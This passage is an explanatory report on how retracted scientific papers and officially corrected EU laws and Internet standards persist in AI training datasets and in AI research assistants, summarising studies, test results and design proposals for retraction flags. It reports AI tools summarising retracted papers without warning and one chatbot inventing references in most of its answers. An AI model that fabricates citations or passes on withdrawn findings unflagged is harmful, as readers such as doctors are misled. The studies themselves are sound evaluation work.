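Copies also need a link to the original note. If notes disappeared at the rate in the 2022–2024 data and nobody updated Bluesky, about 280 of the 916 matching posts would carry a note that X no longer showed. With a link, Bluesky could remove the copies automatically. But then a campaign that brought down a note on X would bring down its copies too, so it might be better for Bluesky to review a note when X withdraws it.

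## Retracted papers and corrected laws in AI systems

When a Community Note disappears, its ratings don't show whether it was wrong. A retraction leaves much less doubt, because the journal publishes a notice that identifies the paper, withdraws it on a known date and normally gives the reason. Lawmakers and standards bodies correct their own documents in a similar way. These should be the easiest later events to act on, because a curation system only has to look up the item, not detect a trend or judge a dispute. But the text often circulates without its correction.

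### Where the corrections are

- Retraction: a journal withdraws a whole paper. COPE's *Retraction Guidelines*, from the Committee on Publication Ethics, advise journals to link the notice to the paper, state who is retracting it and why, and let everyone read the notice for free.
- Corrigendum: the European Union corrects an error in a published law. The original publication stays as it was, and the corrigendum gives the words that people should read instead. The EU's legal website, EUR-Lex, also offers consolidated versions that include the correction.
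- Erratum: the RFC Editor, which publishes Internet standards (called RFCs), lists reported errors and marks some of the corrections as "Verified".

Each correction is a separate document, so a copy of the original can circulate for years with no sign of a problem. But software can find the corrections. Crossref, a registry of research papers, lets programs look up retractions reported by publishers and by Retraction Watch, a group that tracks them by hand. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026) reports that Retraction Watch lists about 61,000 retractions from 2010 to 2025, and that journals now retract about two papers in every thousand each year.

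### Corrections missing from training data

For *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) registered a plan for each step before searching four public datasets used to train language models.

| Dataset | Searched for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EurlexResources (EU laws) | 2,082 corrected errors | 1,989 still in the erroneous form (95.5%) |
| FineWeb-2 (French and Italian web pages) | 1,764 corrected errors in EU laws | At least 124 copied (7.0%) |
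| A sample of FineWeb (English web pages) | 2,321 verified errata | At least 60 copied (2.6%) |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 38,422 retracted papers | About 12,200 present, 79% of them with no mention of the retraction |

EurlexResources holds laws as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda in it, so a figure close to 100 percent is unsurprising. Many of the errors are trivial, but in a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable category, and without it the number is 20. The French text of a 2002 directive, for example, required certain records to be kept for "at least one year". A corrigendum changed this to two years, but the dataset still has one.

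The count of copied errata is less reliable. It includes pages collected more than a month after somebody reported the error. If Gracia counts from the erratum's last update instead, only 2 of the 60 remain.

All the retracted papers in peS2o were retracted before December 2022. To get the 79 percent figure, Gracia took 145 of them and looked for any mention of the retraction elsewhere in the corpus. Developers usually combine several datasets, so a model trained on peS2o may also have been trained on some of the retraction notices from another dataset.

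The study has serious limits. One AI model, Claude, did the readings and judgments and checked them with further readings. The only human reviewer was a law student, who looked at a few examples. Six controls failed. In the legal search, for instance, only 24 of 30 test cases were right at first. Gracia then changed the search rule, and a new sample passed 30 out of 30. Gracia also has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops knowledge tools for businesses. In the study's favor, Gracia published the data and reported the failures. The legal figure is probably about right despite the changed rule, because a dataset without corrigenda is unlikely to contain many corrections.

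### Old and corrected text side by side

Gracia next wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the published and corrected texts, and put them to five models without supplying any documents. Of the 295 answers, 168 did not commit to either version. Only one answer was some form of "I don't know." The models gave the erroneous version in 57 of the other 127 answers, or 45 percent (margin of error 31 to 60 percent), which is about what guessing would produce.

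No questions covered passages that had never been corrected. The models may know little about obscure regulations, in which case the missing corrigenda explain only part of their errors.

A further experiment is more useful because it separates knowing the text from knowing its status. The models saw the published and corrected passages together and had to choose the one that applies. Gracia showed every pair in both orders and under three conditions, collecting 1,770 answers in total.

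| What the model saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages | 53.4% |
| The passages, the name of the law and the location | 53.4% |
| The same, with each passage dated and labeled as original text or corrigendum | 92.9% |

Without the labels, the four larger models picked whichever passage came second in 82 to 95 percent of cases. A model that always did this would be right half the time, since each version comes second once. The four models chose the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. With the labels, they did so for 235 of 236 pairs and chose the corrected version 99 to 100 percent of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose the corrected version only 65 percent of the time with the labels.

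This part of the study also depends least on Claude's judgment, because the answers were "A" or "B" and the EU had already settled which was right. It supports attaching a status and a date to every item a model reads, since a capable model can use a label that identifies which version of a law applies but can't work this out from the wording.

The test was easy, however, because the label "corrigendum" almost reveals the answer. The dates and labels appeared together, so the experiment can't show whether a date alone would be enough. The models also always saw both passages. An assistant that retrieves only the 2002 directive would need a label that states the correction, such as "corrected: read 'two years'".

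The experiment tested labels in a prompt, where they are present when the model answers. It didn't test labels in training data, where a model might learn a sentence without learning the label attached to it. Gracia also didn't show that the datasets caused the wrong answers. A language model preferred the erroneous passage in 54.6 percent of pairs before training on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources, and in 53.0 percent afterward. Gracia had predicted that the training would clearly increase this preference.

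### Asking a model whether a paper was retracted

A user could try asking the model directly whether an article has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models this about 161 retracted articles, giving them each article's title and abstract. The models ran offline, so they had only their training to rely on. Thelwall chose articles that had drawn a lot of attention online and whose retractions were at least nine months older than the models' training data, to give the models the best chance of knowing.

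GPT OSS 120B recognized 29 of the retractions (18 percent), Gemma 3 recognized 25 (16 percent) and DeepSeek R1 recognized 19 (12 percent). All three missed the same 125 articles. They agreed far more often than chance would predict, so they had learned something about a few famous cases. But their explanations were usually wrong, and the explanation for a "no" was often that the abstract didn't mention a retraction.

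The models seldom reported a valid paper as retracted. Given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 valid articles, they did so in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers. Even so, their warnings may be unreliable when few of the papers checked have been retracted. Suppose a model that recognizes 18 percent of retractions checks 10,000 papers, of which 20 have been retracted. It finds about 4 of the 20 and misses 16. At the false-alarm rate in Thelwall's test, it also flags about 6 valid papers, so most of its warnings are wrong.

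A model has to get a paper's retraction status from an outside record, because reading the paper more closely doesn't help. When Thelwall asked models to look for clear errors in the methods of valid articles, they flagged supposed errors in most of them, and Gemma 3 did so in nearly all.

### Retraction checks in search tools

Scholarly assistants search a collection of papers, rank the results and pass the best ones to a language model, which writes the answer. This lets them check the papers against a record of retractions. They could remove retracted papers before ranking, or keep them and pass on a warning.

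In June 2025, reporters tested four tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) gives the results and the companies' replies.

| Tool | Retracted papers used | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 5 | It removes papers that the research catalogue OpenAlex marks as retracted |
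| Perplexity | 11 | It doesn't claim to be 100 percent accurate |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | It has no automatic check |
| Consensus | 18 | It has since added retraction data from several sources |

None of the answers mentioned a retraction. When the reporters retested Consensus on the same papers in August, it cited only 5. Other changes to the product could have contributed, but the result is good evidence that looking papers up in a database works but misses some.

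Tools built for research don't necessarily do better than general chatbots at handling retracted papers. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for a topic overview, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 got all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. The three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. SciSpace also included 8 of the papers in its topic overviews without a warning.

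Under the strict scoring, an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. Fifteen papers are also too few to rank the tools reliably. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools may have used fixed databases that their developers seldom updated.

A tool can also have a paper's retraction on record and omit it from its answer. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested assistants with a little-known retracted paper. He reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that the search pages of scite and Primo marked papers as retracted, but their assistants summarized them without a warning. Another tool, Undermind, gave a warning only when the title it had on record included the word "RETRACTED". Ai2 ScholarQA had passed an earlier test with a famous retraction, possibly because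 other papers discussed that retraction, but it missed the little-known one.

Retractions are even harder to handle in uploaded files. Tay gave OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models at the time, a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across it, and both summarized the paper without mentioning the retraction. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that when librarians asked SciSpace whether an article had been retracted, it replied that this was "not discussed in the paper". Tay recommends that software use ordinary code to extract the paper's identifier from the file, look up its status and add the warning, so that the warning doesn't depend on the language model detecting a stamp.

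A tool that seldom cites retracted papers isn't necessarily safe. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots questions that each pointed to one of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and recognized the retraction in 46. Grok 3 used them in 69 and recognized it in 32. DeepSeek used only one, but it invented references in 82 of its answers.

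Most of these tests are from 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models, but the problem remains. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, and it recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in 2017. For a question about the immune system, it recommended one retracted in 2024 for falsified data. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but the first shows that ChatGPT can still recommend a paper nine years after its retraction.

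### Why deleting a retracted paper can be worse than flagging it

Journals don't delete retracted papers, although deletion is the simplest remedy for a collection. COPE advises them to keep retracted articles in their archives and mark them clearly. JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*, a guide for editors, allows full removal only in rare cases, such as a defamatory article or a court order.

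Suppose a doctor read a study in 2023 reporting that a drug shrinks a certain tumor, and the journal retracted the study in 2025 because the data were false. The doctor now asks an assistant about the drug. If the developers have deleted the study, the assistant will report finding no such evidence, and the doctor may well assume that its search missed the study. If they have instead flagged it as retracted, the assistant can explain that the journal withdrew it and why.

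Deletion can also make a correct answer look wrong. If an assistant replies that the records must be kept for two years, a reader who checks the directive as first published will see one year instead. The assistant needs to give the right number and mention the corrigendum.

Deleting a retracted paper doesn't take its claim out of circulation either. In a separate sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that 53 percent had been cited at least a year after retraction. A system that keeps the retracted paper on record can trace the work that cites it. The University of Stirling's *New* library service does this and has flagged more than 500,000 articles that cite retracted papers. A flag is only a reason to look closer, since an article may cite a retracted study in passing or to criticize it.

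For most questions, a tool should probably not use a retracted paper as evidence but should keep its record available for anyone who asks about it. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools could exclude or clearly flag such papers, and that general chatbots should tell users about the retraction, because people may want a paper for historical reasons. According to Clarivate's *Retraction awareness*, ordinary search in the research database Web of Science shows retracted papers with the reasons for retraction, while the database's AI assistant leaves them out of its answers. Someone who uses only the assistant may therefore never learn that a paper they rely on has been retracted.

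An evaluation can miss this difference. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score for AI systems that use scientific literature:

score = 1 − retracted papers used as support without a warning / all citations used as support

If an answer cites 20 papers in support and one of them is an unflagged retraction, the score is 0.95. Adding a warning raises it to 1, but so does deleting the paper, in which case the doctor never learns of the retraction. A test should therefore include direct questions about retracted papers. Chauhan also points out that retractions are so rare that a tool which ignores them may still score about 0.998 on ordinary questions, so the score is informative only on topics where retracted papers are common.

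### What the flag should contain

A yes-or-no field for retraction loses information about what happened to a paper. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* found that OpenAlex had received accurate data from Crossref but reduced it to a single field, "is_retracted", and misclassified papers as a result. A corrected typo should affect a paper's ranking less than invented data does. An expression of concern, in which a journal warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it, should have an effect between the two.

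The reason for a retraction also matters. Of the retraction notices for the papers Gracia matched, 27 percent cited errors or unreliable results, 22 percent cited a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) or manipulated peer review, and 10 percent cited duplicate publication. One notice can give several reasons. A finding that was published twice may still be true, so a tool could direct readers to the remaining copy.

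A useful record would therefore include the type of notice, its date, the reason, a link and, for a corrected law, the new wording. Staff could update the record without retraining the model, much as Xiaohongshu's moderators relabel cases in their library. The record should also draw on more than one source. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* compared 11 databases, whose combined list had 85,392 entries, and found that they disagreed widely about which papers had been retracted.

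The date helps systems reach people who used the paper before the notice appeared. Clarivate's reference manager, EndNote, checks a user's saved papers and displays a warning next to a retracted one when the user cites it in Microsoft Word. An assistant could do something similar if it recorded the papers it used for each answer. The doctor who asked about the drug in 2024 could then get a message when the retraction came in 2025.
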